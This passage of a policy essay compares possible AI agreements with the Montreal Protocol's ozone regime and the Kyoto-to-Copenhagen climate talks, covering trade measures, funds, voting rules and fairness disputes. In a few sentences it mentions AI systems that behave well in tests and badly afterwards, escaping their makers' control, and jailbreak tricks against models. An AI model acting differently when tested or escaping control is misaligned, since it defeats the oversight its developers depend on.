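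European governments refused to follow the United States in banning CFC aerosols. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs, and its ministers listened closely to the producer Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). The European Community settled for voluntary codes, and Europe overtook the United States as the main source of emissions. In 1983 the United States proposed that other countries copy its ban. The Europeans rejected the proposal, which would have cost Americans almost nothing because they had already stopped using the sprays.

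By 1985 the two sides could agree only on the Vienna Convention, which committed its members to cooperate and to negotiate further measures but did not require any cuts. Communist governments joined early. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1988) lists the Byelorussian Soviet republic among the first to ratify.

In 1986 DuPont reversed its position and supported an international freeze on CFC emissions. Sunstein thinks its reasons remain unclear but suggests several. The company had made progress on substitutes, CFCs were not especially profitable, and it worried about its reputation. It also expected to do better than foreign competitors in a market for new chemicals, if the rules covered those competitors too. DuPont warned that production would move to countries that had not signed unless the agreement was as broad as possible. Some Europeans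 suspected that American producers had secretly developed substitutes and that the Reagan administration was acting for them.

A Chinese official might similarly suspect that American AI safety proposals are meant to protect American companies. In the ozone talks, that suspicion did not prevent an agreement, partly because European companies could also develop substitutes. By 1990, ICI had seen the commercial opportunity in substitutes, and the European Community was calling for a complete phase-out.

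Serious bargaining began in December 1986, and the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole added to the pressure. The United States proposed a cut of 95 percent, and the European Community offered a freeze. In September 1987, at a meeting of more than 60 countries in Montreal, they compromised on 50 percent. Members would freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level from 1989, then cut it by a fifth from 1993 and by half from 1998. They would also freeze halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992.

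The ozone treaty's limits applied to a weighted total. Each country multiplied its tonnage of each chemical by a number representing how much that chemical damages ozone, then added up the results. CFC-113 had a weight of 0.8, so 100 tonnes counted as 80. A country could therefore start with whichever cuts were cheapest, and governments did not have to bargain over every product.

### Planned economies and poor ones

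Unlike market economies, the Soviet Union had a five-year plan with the force of law. The plan for 1986 to 1990 provided for new CFC plants, so a freeze at the 1986 level would have overturned it.

The negotiators got round this with a clause in the treaty, published in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). A country could add a new plant's output to its 1986 baseline if the plant was under construction or on order before 16 September 1987 and provided for in national legislation before 1987. The country had to finish the plant by 31 December 1990, and its annual consumption could not rise above half a kilogram per person. The clause does not name the Soviet Union, but the deadline for finishing plants is the last day of the Soviet five-year plan. The Soviet Union joined in time for the treaty to take effect in January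 1989. A comparable clause in an AI agreement might exempt data centres already under construction, up to some ceiling.

The developing countries had a stronger complaint. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people were responsible for more than 90 percent of its CFCs. Article 5 of the treaty partly addressed this by letting a developing country delay every step by ten years, as long as its consumption stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person.

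The allowance of 0.3 kilograms per person was generous for countries as large as China and India. China had about 1.1 billion people in 1987 and India about 800 million, so together they could have consumed some 570,000 tonnes a year. The whole world had used roughly a million tonnes in 1986. Outside the treaty, the two countries would have had no limit, so they could have undone most of the cuts the rich countries had agreed to.

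China and India stayed out of the treaty at first. They wanted money and technology, and India worried about depending on foreign companies for the substitutes. In London in 1990, the members agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund. Rich countries would pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost to a developing country of switching to a substitute. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

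Accounts of the fund's size differ. Sunstein puts it at $400 million initially, but the governments in London agreed on $160 million for the first three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) puts total contributions at $5 billion by November 2023. *Lessons from Ozone* says the fund had paid out over $4 billion by that year, which is compatible because the fund collects money before spending it. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, the members agreed in November 2026 on a $695 million budget for the next three years, a little under half of it left over from earlier contributions.

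These are small sums for bringing the world's two most populous countries into a treaty. The fund's voting rules also mattered to governments that distrusted each other. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its committee, and a decision needs a majority in each group, so neither the donors nor the recipients can make decisions alone.

### Making it costly to stay out

The treaty also penalised outsiders through trade measures, rules that restrict trade with states outside an agreement or in breach of it. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and were later to ban imports of products containing CFCs. From 1993, developing members could not export CFCs to non-members. Rich members still could, but they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their own consumption, so every tonne sold to a non-member counted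 against the seller's own consumption limit. A non-member could avoid the import bans by meeting the same limits as members and supplying the data to prove it.

The earlier example of ten states shows how such rules can overcome free riding. Each state that makes a cut pays 3, and each cut benefits every one of the ten states by 1. Suppose that a state outside the agreement also loses 0.5 in trade for every state inside it. If *k* other states have joined, the next state gets (*k* + 1) − 3 by joining and *k* − 0.5*k* by staying out.

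| Other states already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 7 | 4.5 |

Staying out is still better when there are few members, but joining is better once more than four other countries are in, and each new member makes joining more attractive for the rest. The example leaves out the cost of trade restrictions to the members themselves, but that cost was small for CFCs because members could buy them from each other.

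The hard part is getting enough states to join that the others want to follow. To address this, the Montreal negotiators had the treaty take effect only when at least 11 states, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals, had ratified it. Companies in states outside the treaty then stood to lose most of their market. Members seldom had to apply the trade measures, since nearly every state joined.

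### Tightening the limits

A cut of 50 percent would not have saved the ozone layer. The treaty succeeded mainly because it included a procedure for changing the limits. From 1990 the members had to review them at least every four years, on the advice of panels of scientists, engineers and economists. They could then tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote, which bound every member, including those that had voted against it. Under the original rule, the countries in the majority also had to account for at least half of total consumption of the chemicals. In 1990 the members replaced that test with a requirement for separate majorities among developed and developing countries.

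To add a new chemical they had to amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

| Year and place | What the members decided |
|---|---|
| 1987, Montreal | Halve CFCs by 1998; freeze halons |
| 1990, London | End CFCs by 2000, with later dates for developing countries; create the fund |
| 1992, Copenhagen | Bring the end of CFCs in developed countries forward to 1996; add HCFCs, a less harmful substitute |
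| 2007, Montreal | Phase out HCFCs faster |
| 2016, Kigali | Reduce HFCs, a substitute that spares ozone but warms the climate |

The Copenhagen limits bound all members from September 1993, ten months after the meeting, as the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records.

The last of these decisions, the Kigali Amendment, extended the treaty beyond its original purpose. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not damage ozone, but some warm the climate thousands of times more than the same amount of carbon dioxide. Companies had adopted them because the treaty phased out the older gases. After seven years of talks, the members agreed to cut HFCs by 80 to 85 percent. Developed countries started in 2019 and most developing countries, including China, in 2024. A smaller group that includes India starts in 2028.

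By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The United States ratified it in 2022 with the votes of more than 20 Republican senators, many of whom would never have supported a general climate treaty. World production of HFCs peaked in 2023. The Secretariat expects the amendment to prevent up to half a degree of warming by 2100.

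### Compliance and the ozone layer today

Members report their own figures. A committee of ten countries examines the reports, names the countries that have fallen behind and helps them catch up. The system has been fairly forgiving. When Russia announced in the mid-1990s that it could not meet the deadline for ending CFCs, the other members restricted its exports, and foreign donors paid to close its plants. Russia stopped production in 2000.

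The most serious known breach came to light in 2018, when atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam, had been rising for several years, although every country should have stopped producing it by 2010. Instruments in South Korea and Japan picked up the gas when the wind blew from eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, traced it to illegal production and use in China, as the Stimson Center recounts. The Chinese government closed illegal plants, and by 2019 emissions had fallen most of the way back toward their earlier level.

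China corrected a violation on its own territory after foreigners exposed it, which is encouraging for anyone hoping for an agreement with Beijing. But only cheap foam was at stake, and the breach lasted about five years. It came to light only because CFCs leak into air that other countries can sample. In November 2026 the treaty's members failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. They are also still trying to explain why atmospheric levels of HFC-23, another potent greenhouse gas, do not match what countries report.

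The treaty has nonetheless reduced the danger. Its members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, but the ozone layer is healing slowly because CFCs can last for a century. According to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization, the latest full scientific assessment, from 2022, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

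A single year's ozone hole can make recovery look faster or slower than it is. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in more than two decades (WMO 2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the size of the 2026 hole to unusual winds and says it could have been one to two million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been as high as in 2000.

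The more worrying trend concerns feedstocks, chemicals that manufacturers use up in making other products. The treaty largely exempts them, on the assumption that little escapes. But the 2022 assessment found larger emissions than expected, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that new research suggests feedstocks and debris from spacecraft could delay recovery by up to a decade.

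### Proposals that copy the treaty for AI

Some advocates of AI safety want governments to restrict models that cross capability thresholds. If a test showed that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, its developer would have to meet certain conditions before releasing it. They compare these thresholds to the specific, measurable targets that scientists gave the ozone negotiators. But a tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever makes it, and chemists could quantify that damage. Nobody has a comparable measure for a model. Governments could count the computing power used in training, but a model's danger does not rise in proportion to it.

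The ozone treaty's calendar would also be too slow for AI. Even an urgent change takes about a year, because countries must see a proposal six months before the vote and the result normally takes effect six months after they are notified. AI companies release several new models in that time. An AI treaty could use the same binding vote but hold it far more often. However, if votes were weighted by computing power, as they once were by CFC consumption, the United States might hold more than half the total and could block any change by itself, while China could not. Separate majorities like those of 1990 would give both countries a veto.

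Others draw on the Montreal Protocol's trade measures and want an AI agreement to penalize countries that leave. Companies from a country that withdrew might lose access to members' markets or face greater liability for harm. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" is named after the nuclear program Atoms for Peace, but it resembles the Montreal Protocol because it too would restrict supplies to non-members.

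The concentration of the chip industry makes such ideas plausible. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI more capable than humans. Under the draft, an international agency would monitor AI chips and prevent large training runs, and states would ban much AI research. Scher estimates that about three factories in the world make the main component of advanced AI chips. The Stimson Center cites a count of 15 manufacturers of ozone-depleting substances when concern about the ozone hole began, so chips may be easier to control at their source than CFCs were.

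Scher lists the Montreal Protocol among several precedents, mainly to show that an AI treaty would not be entirely new, but acknowledges the differences. The market for CFCs was worth around $10 billion, while the chip designer Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in 2025. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures a market and the other the value of a company's shares. Scher suggests that the AI industry is something like 30 times larger than the CFC industry was. Even so, its owners have far more to lose than DuPont did, and far more money for lobbying.

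Withholding chips gives China in particular no reason to join, because the United States already restricts their sale to China whether or not Beijing signs anything. China has responded by trying to build its own chip industry. For access to chips to work as an incentive, as access to CFCs did, Washington would have to promise to relax its export controls in return for restraint. That would be a side payment, a benefit that makes joining worthwhile for a state. It would be much harder to approve than the ozone fund, because Congress might pay for refrigerators in China but balk at chips that could also strengthen the Chinese army.

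The United States and China are also too large for other countries to push into an agreement. In the ten-state example, outsiders join because they face a bloc that has already formed, and for AI no such bloc is possible without both countries. The Montreal design is therefore most useful after the two have reached a bargain, when they would need to stop companies from moving to a third country. The ozone negotiations do not show whether they could reach that bargain, because the main dispute over ozone was between the United States and its European allies, who competed commercially but did not fear conquest by each other.

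### Whether AI has a substitute

The most common objection to this comparison is that AI has no substitute. Refrigerator owners want cold food and don't care which gas cools it, so companies could replace the gas without losing customers. With AI, the ability that makes a model valuable is often what makes it dangerous. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software could be used by the bank or by a thief. Scher accepts that more powerful AI tends to be more dangerous.

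Supporters of the comparison can reply that a substitute need only replace the dangerous ways of building AI. A company could train a system for one task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, instead of a general agent that can act on its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed systems that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. Partial substitutes already exist for models that criminals can easily misuse. In the American tests that Knight and Singer cite, tricks that usually worked on DeepSeek's models seldom worked on comparable American ones, so developers can make a model much harder to abuse without making it useless. Such safeguards protect far less once anyone can download the model and remove them.

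The history of CFCs partly supports this reply. Not all the substitutes were ready when governments signed the treaty in 1987. *Lessons from Ozone* reports that DuPont had argued for years that there were no workable substitutes, then announced some shortly after the signing. Sunstein adds that American producers were keener to develop substitutes when they could expect an international market. A treaty that limited the riskiest kinds of AI might likewise give companies a reason to invest in safer kinds.

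But chemists in 1987 had a good idea of which molecules to try, and they could put one in a refrigerator and see whether it worked. AI researchers do not yet know how to show that a very capable system is safe, and a system might behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Solving one problem can also leave or worsen another. HFCs helped protect the ozone layer but added to global warming, and the treaty's members did not agree to limit them until 2016. Similarly, a government could still use an AI system in a war even if the system never escaped its makers' control.

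Rivals would also have to be able to adopt a substitute for AI without falling behind each other. A slightly worse refrigerant makes cold food a little more expensive, but a country that uses slightly worse AI in its armed forces or cyber defences may fear defeat, and will be tempted to keep the dangerous version in reserve. The ozone precedent therefore fits best where making AI safer barely reduces its capability, as with filters that stop a public chatbot from helping to design a pathogen. The United States banned CFCs first in spray cans, which people could easily do without, and allowed them for years in uses that were harder to replace. The most capable general AI systems resemble those harder uses, since both governments want them and no one has yet built a safer kind that does the same work.

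## The case that AI resembles the climate talks from Kyoto to Copenhagen

Most human emissions of carbon dioxide come from burning coal, oil and gas, and in the 1990s every large economy ran on those fuels. Limiting emissions therefore came close to limiting economic growth, so for most of two decades governments refused to be the first to limit emissions, even when they accepted the same science.

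People who think AI resembles the climate talks argue that AI, like energy, is becoming part of how economies grow. A country can replace the gas in its refrigerators almost unnoticed, but it can't give up energy, and it may soon be unable to give up AI either. Limits would then most hold back the countries with the most growing left to do, so a country that is behind may see a limit as a way to keep it there, even if the leading country thinks the limit treats them equally. Each side can in good conscience wait years for the other to accept limits first, because each can cite a principle of fairness.

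Two rules that sound fair can give very different results. Suppose a rich country has 300 million people who each emit 20 tonnes a year, and a poor one has 1.3 billion who each emit 5. Together they emit 12.5 billion tonnes a year, and they want to cut this by a fifth, to 10 billion.

| Rule | Rich country, tonnes per person | Poor country, tonnes per person |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 20 | 5 |
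| Each country cuts by a fifth | 16 | 4 |
| Everyone gets the same allowance | 6.25 | 6.25 |

Equal percentage cuts and equal allowances per person protect the climate equally well, but each government can reject the other's preferred rule in good faith. Under equal percentage cuts, the average person in the rich country still emits four times as much as the average person in the poor one. Under equal allowances, the rich country must cut its emissions by 69 percent, while the poor one may raise its own by 25 percent.

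### One principle, two readings

Governments wrote the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities into two texts in 1992. One of them was a political statement, the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). In its Principle 7, the developed countries acknowledged a special responsibility because of the pressure their societies put on the global environment and the technology and money they had.

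The climate convention of the same year is a binding treaty, and its wording is more guarded. In Article 3.1 (United Nations, 1992), the parties agreed to protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and that developed countries "should take the lead". The article does not mention the pressure that rich societies had put on the environment. The legal scholar Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, attributes this to caution, because negotiators examined a text that would bind them much more closely. The convention's preamble acknowledges that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, but it attaches no duty to that fact.

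The United States attached conditions even to the Rio wording. It filed a written reservation to Principle 7, rejecting any interpretation that made it legally liable or reduced developing countries' responsibility. It also opposed Principle 3, on the right to development, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks.

IISD's *Global Climate Change Governance* points out that governments agreed that rich countries should lead, but not on why. If they should lead because they were to blame for past emissions, they owed a debt for the carbon they had already put into the air. If they should lead because they could afford to, so should any other country that became able to afford it. The two reasons differ most for a country that is industrializing fast and has a short history of emissions, because it owes little under the first but its duties grow every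 year under the second.

Governments mostly favoured the interpretation of fairness that required less of them. Climate Strategies' *Fairness in the eyes of parties to the Paris Agreement* counted appeals to fairness in negotiating documents from the three years before the 2015 agreement. Australia, Canada, the United States and Russia appealed to capability in more than 75 percent of cases, while Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia appealed mostly to responsibility.

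The International Court of Justice partly supported each side in an advisory opinion in July 2025. The judges held that past emissions count in dividing the burden, alongside current capabilities, and that a country's status as developed or developing can change. Rajamani thinks the finding on past emissions settles a long dispute in law, but doubts that the existing climate institutions can put it into practice.

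### A list with no way off it

The convention's drafters used a list to separate developed countries from developing ones. Annex I named the 1992 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, along with former communist countries that were moving to a market economy. Every other country counted as developing. Rajamani notes that countries put themselves on the list, with no test of income or emissions.

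The Annex I list was a poor guide to wealth from the start. *Different Perspectives on Differentiated Responsibilities* (Pauw, Bauer and colleagues, 2014) reports that about 40 countries outside it had a higher income per person in 1992 than the five poorest countries on it. Singapore, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait counted as developing. A country could join the list only with its own consent, and few had any reason to volunteer. Malta joined in 2009 because it already had similar duties as a member of the European Union.

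The ozone treaty had also given developing countries easier terms, but with a deadline and a ceiling on consumption. Under the climate list, rich countries went first, and the text set no ceiling for other countries and no date for them to follow.

Article 4.7 gave developing countries a further reason to wait. Their implementation of their commitments would depend on how much money and technology rich countries supplied, and would take into account that growth and ending poverty were developing countries' "first and overriding priorities". A developing country that did little could therefore reply that rich countries had not yet provided this support.

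### Berlin, the Senate and Kyoto

Under the convention, the Annex I countries had a non-binding aim of bringing their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000. At their first conference, held in Berlin in April 1995, the parties agreed to negotiate stronger commitments for these countries by 1997. Under this Berlin Mandate, developing countries would take on no new commitments in that round. The India Forum's *Case Remains for 'Common but Differentiated Responsibility' in Climate Mitigation* traces the exemption to the convention, in which governments had already recognised that developing countries' share of emissions would have to grow to meet their social and development needs.

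This was defensible as a first step, and the Clinton administration accepted it, but the US Senate did not. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records that on 25 July 1997 senators voted 95 to 0, with five not voting, for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-producing West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska.

In the Byrd–Hagel resolution (*S. Res. 98*, 1997), the U.S. Senate declared that the United States should not sign any agreement that limited the emissions of Annex I countries unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. The Senate also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The senators expected developing countries to overtake the United States and the rest of the OECD in emissions as early as 2015, and they feared losing jobs and trade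 to countries without limits. The State Department had proposed to take up limits for developing countries after Kyoto, but the Senate rejected this sequence as unfair and inadequate for the climate.

The resolution didn't bind the president, but it amounted to a warning because a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. In October Clinton promised that the United States would accept no binding obligations unless "key developing nations meaningfully participate". American negotiators therefore went to Kyoto unable to satisfy both the Berlin Mandate, which ruled out new commitments for developing countries, and the Senate, which would accept no treaty without them.

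The Kyoto negotiators followed the Berlin Mandate. In December 1997 the industrialised countries agreed to cut their emissions to an average of 5.2 percent below the 1990 level over 2008 to 2012. The American target was a 7 percent cut, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty*. China, India and the other developing countries got no targets, and Article 10 of the Kyoto Protocol restated that they were taking on no new commitments.

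The small island states, which feared being submerged, wanted to let developing countries adopt voluntary targets. Pauw and colleagues report that the larger developing countries refused even this. A voluntary target would have required nothing of them unless they adopted one, so they presumably objected to the precedent. Once one developing country had taken a target, others would have had to explain why they hadn't. Brazil offered a formula that would have set each rich country's limit according to its share of the warming so far. The rich countries rejected it because it put the whole burden on them.

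Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, saying that it exempted most of the world, including China and India, and would harm the American economy. The Senate had raised the same two objections in 1997. Eight years after Bush's decision, the conservative Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* argued that any new treaty open to those objections should be rejected, as Kyoto had been.

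The European Union persuaded enough other countries to ratify the protocol for it to take effect in February 2005 without the United States. American emissions in 2000 were well above the 1990 level that the convention had asked for. The convention also called for rich countries to take the lead, but the United States, the richest of them, had rejected the protocol.

### China outgrows the list

In 1990 China emitted less than half as much carbon dioxide as the United States. It overtook the United States in about 2006, after several years of building coal-fired power stations faster than any country ever had. Developing countries as a group overtook the rich ones around 2008, seven years earlier than the senators had forecast.

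This undid the premise of the 1992 list that rich countries could deal with most of the problem among themselves while poor ones caught up. Pauw and colleagues conclude that industrialised countries could no longer prevent dangerous warming alone, however ambitious their efforts. By 2009 China and the United States together produced about two fifths of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and neither had a binding limit.

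But China's total was large partly because it had more than four times as many people as the United States. How countries compared depended on the measure used. Pauw and colleagues give per-person figures and cite a study by Ellermann, Höhne and Müller that added up emissions from 1890 onward. Ellermann and colleagues then repeated the sum after allowing every person an equal amount of emissions.

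| Measure | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases per person, 2010 | 21.6 tonnes | 8.3 tonnes | 2.2 tonnes |
| Share of world emissions since 1890 | 19.7% | 10.8% | 3.9% |
| The same share, after an equal allowance per person | 25.6% | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| Share of fossil carbon dioxide, about 2009 | about 17% | about 25% | about 5% |

India had a strong case on any of these measures. Its emissions per person were about a tenth of America's, and hundreds of millions of its people were very poor, many without electricity. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so rich countries had already used up much of the room poorer ones would need for their own emissions. A fair share of what remained would have left India free to grow for decades. China could make much the same case in 2009, though it was becoming less convincing each year. China also pointed out that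 a good part of the emissions it was blamed for came from making goods for people in rich countries.

The American reply also had merit. People who burned coal in 1900 did not know they were changing the climate. If countries are to blame only for emissions they knew were harmful, the count might start in 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body, published its first report. That would shift much of the blame to newer polluters. Todd Stern, President Obama's climate envoy, also argued that history "does not stop" and that the emissions of the emerging economies would soon be history too. Warming depends on total emissions, not emissions per person. A treaty that capped American factories but not Chinese ones might also move some production to China without reducing emissions.

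Ellermann and colleagues could calculate what each country had emitted under a given rule, but choosing the rule was a political decision that no scientific finding could have settled. Each government knew what each rule would cost it.

### Two tracks to Copenhagen

In December 2007, in Bali, governments gave themselves two years to agree on what would follow Kyoto's first targets. They ran two negotiations at once. In one, the countries with Kyoto targets would discuss their next round of cuts, without the United States. In the other, all countries would discuss action under the convention. As part of this second negotiation, developing countries agreed for the first time to consider "nationally appropriate" actions of their own, supported by money and technology from rich countries. The talks ran a day over, largely because India wanted wording that made rich countries' support as open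 to checking as poor countries' actions. The American delegation at first refused, but gave way after other delegates booed it.

Holding two negotiations kept everyone talking but also preserved the old division between rich and developing countries. China and India wanted to keep the Kyoto Protocol because it bound only rich countries. The United States would not join anything like it. The Europeans did not want to remain bound while China and the United States, the two largest emitters, were not, and in 2009 they proposed moving the useful parts of Kyoto into a single new treaty. Developing countries accused them of trying to end the protocol.

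In late November 2009 Obama announced an American emissions target, and the next day China pledged to reduce its carbon intensity, the amount of carbon dioxide emitted for each unit of economic output. India made a similar pledge about a week later. All three promises were unilateral, and the Chinese and Indian ones allowed emissions to grow substantially. An economy that expands by 8 percent a year more than triples in 15 years, so its emissions can nearly double even if its intensity falls by 40 percent.

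The main demands at Copenhagen were as follows.

| Party | What it offered | What it wanted from others |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 17 percent below 2005 by 2020, under its own laws | Pledges from the large developing countries, and outside scrutiny of them |
| China | Carbon intensity 40 to 45 percent below 2005 by 2020 | Binding cuts by rich countries of at least 40 percent below 1990; money and technology; no binding limit on itself |
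| India | Carbon intensity 20 to 25 percent below 2005 by 2020 | A second round of Kyoto targets for the rich; recognition of equal rights per person; money and technology |
| European Union | 20 percent below 1990 by 2020, or 30 percent if others did as much | One binding treaty for all; developing countries to end up 15 to 30 percent below their expected emissions |
| Small island states | Little to cut | A binding treaty that held warming below 1.5°C; cuts of at least 45 percent by the rich and slower growth in emissions elsewhere |

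Several of these offers were conditional. The European Union held back ten percentage points of its cut until other countries acted. Obama's target was only about 4 percent below the 1990 level, and he could not go further because it depended on a climate bill that the Senate had not passed. WRI's *What Is Equity in the Context of Climate Negotiations?* describes the dispute as a tug-of-war in which countries hesitated to promise more without assurances that others would act too.

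### The accord that the conference would not adopt

Nearly 115 leaders came to Copenhagen in December 2009. The officials negotiating ahead of them had started that summer from a draft of almost 200 pages and had not settled the main disputes, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009). Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, asked the conference to formally discuss a new binding protocol. China, India and Saudi Arabia opposed this, which put the poorest and most exposed countries in open disagreement with the largest members of their own bloc. The Danish hosts made things worse by offering their own texts, which many delegations refused to consider.

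On the last day, a group of about 25 leaders and ministers took over the negotiations. Obama, the Chinese premier Wen Jiabao and the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa settled the hardest points that evening. In the resulting accord, the leaders recognised the need to keep warming below 2°C and agreed to consider 1.5°C in a review by 2015 (Bodansky 2010, *The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord*). Each rich country would choose its own 2020 target, baseline year and method of counting emissions. Developing countries would list the actions they intended to take and report on them every two years. Rich countries promised close to $30 billion for 2010 to 2012 and set a goal of raising $100 billion a year by 2020, on condition that developing countries took meaningful action and let others see what they were doing.

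Washington and Beijing compromised on outside scrutiny. Foreign experts would verify only foreign-funded projects. Everything else would go through "international consultations and analysis", under rules that respected national sovereignty.

The leaders could not agree on a long-term limit for the world's emissions. The G8 group of rich countries had endorsed halving them by 2050, and rich countries had talked of cutting their own by 80 percent. Participants later said that China had led the resistance. Together, the two targets would have put a tight limit on China and India, although neither target named them. In 1990 the rich countries produced roughly 67 of every 100 tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide and the rest of the world 33. Halving the total would leave 50 tonnes, of which the rich countries would emit 13 after their 80 percent cut. Everyone else would have 37, only slightly more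 than in 1990, and their emissions had already more than doubled since then.

Obama called the deal "a meaningful and unprecedented breakthrough", as Grist reported, and left for home. At three in the morning the Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, presented it to the full conference and gave delegates an hour to read it. Many had already learned of the agreement from the news. Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan objected that a few governments had bypassed the rest. Khor (2009), in *Copenhagen ends by only “noting” an Accord after much wrangling*, gives the developing countries' side and blames the secretive way the Danes ran the leaders' meeting. Tuvalu's delegate also called it disrespectful to announce a deal in public before the conference had seen it, and said the text lacked a scientific basis and did not guarantee that Kyoto would continue.

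The African Union, the least developed countries and most of the small islands supported the accord, but a handful of objectors were enough to block its adoption. The climate convention's members had never agreed on a voting rule, so they decided everything by consensus. At the start of the conference, Papua New Guinea had proposed allowing decisions by a two-thirds majority, but there was no consensus for that change. By contrast, members of the ozone treaty could tighten its limits by a two-thirds vote. After an all-night session, the delegates could only agree to "take note" of the accord, which gave it some standing but not the conference's approval.

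By February 2010 more than 90 countries, with over 80 percent of the world's emissions, had submitted plans or asked to associate themselves with the Copenhagen Accord. Their pledges were too small to meet the 2°C goal. Bodansky nevertheless saw a real shift, because China, India, Brazil and South Africa had put their own promises into an international document for the first time. That began to break what negotiators called the "firewall" between developed and developing countries, 17 years after the 1992 climate convention.

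### Development, or an excuse not to pay?

The legal scholar Christopher Stone blamed the stalemate chiefly on the principle of differentiated responsibilities, according to *Common but Differentiated Responsibilities*, a law article written before the Paris Agreement. A more charitable view is that the principle only described an existing conflict, which different wording could not have resolved because countries at different stages of development needed different things from the atmosphere.

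There is good evidence for the kinder view, that India and China's position was not a pretext. The two countries took nearly the same position despite having opposite political systems. India kept to it under several governments, and when one environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, tried to soften it, politicians in his own party and Indian environmental groups attacked him. A government with hundreds of millions of poor citizens and cheap coal could not easily promise to burn less of it.

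Poverty does not fully explain why some developing countries resisted binding limits, since the poorest were often the keenest on them. The small islands and many of the least developed countries wanted binding limits on every large emitter, including China and India. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which were rich by any ordinary measure, used their status as developing countries to protect themselves and helped to block a new protocol. They sold oil, so they had good reason to want the talks to fail.

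China is the hardest case to judge. By 2009 it was already restructuring its industry to use less energy, for cleaner air and secure supplies, and its Copenhagen pledge largely described what it meant to do anyway. But it refused a legal obligation whose fulfillment foreigners could inspect. Its development goals explain why it wanted room to grow, but not fully why it wouldn't bind itself to its own plan. Part of the reason must have been concern for its sovereignty and fear that one modest promise would lead to demands for a larger one.

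Rich countries also used the principle as an excuse for inaction. A senator who opposed all climate policy could vote for Byrd–Hagel alongside treaty supporters such as John Kerry, without having to explain what the United States should do instead. When Bush rejected Kyoto because it exempted China, his government could still have cut American emissions by other means, but it did almost nothing. The standoff let each side blame the other for inaction that suited powerful people on both sides.

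An offer of money might have shown which objections were real and which were excuses, as it did over ozone. The first fund under the ozone treaty came to at most $240 million over three years, and China and India joined once it existed. The Copenhagen goal of $100 billion a year was more than a thousand times as much per year, yet neither country made a binding commitment in return. It was also only a goal, and governments hoped to raise part of the money from private investment. When a hazard comes from the whole energy system, a payment large enough to win agreement is probably too large for any parliament to approve, as poorer countries know.

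Bodansky (2010), in *The International Climate Change Regime*, rejected the idea that bad chairing had ruined Copenhagen and judged the problems in the UN talks to be more fundamental. The quarrels over procedure explain why the conference only took note of the accord, but not why the accord was so weak before the conference saw it.

### From climate conferences to AI summits

Governments have held AI summits since November 2023, when Britain invited the United States, China and others to Bletchley Park. Meetings followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In Paris, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a mild declaration. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025), written days later, makes the most direct comparison with the climate conferences.

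Perlo draws two warnings from the climate talks. The first is that governments took 21 years of conferences to reach the Paris Agreement, whose core promises to cut emissions are not binding, and AI will develop too fast for talks that long. The second is that exempting China from the Kyoto targets produced a backlash in Washington that the negotiators should have foreseen. The dispute over China's status continued after Kyoto, and in 2023 the House of Representatives unanimously passed a bill called the "PRC Is Not a Developing Country Act". An AI treaty that gave China easier terms because it was behind would face the same opposition in Congress.

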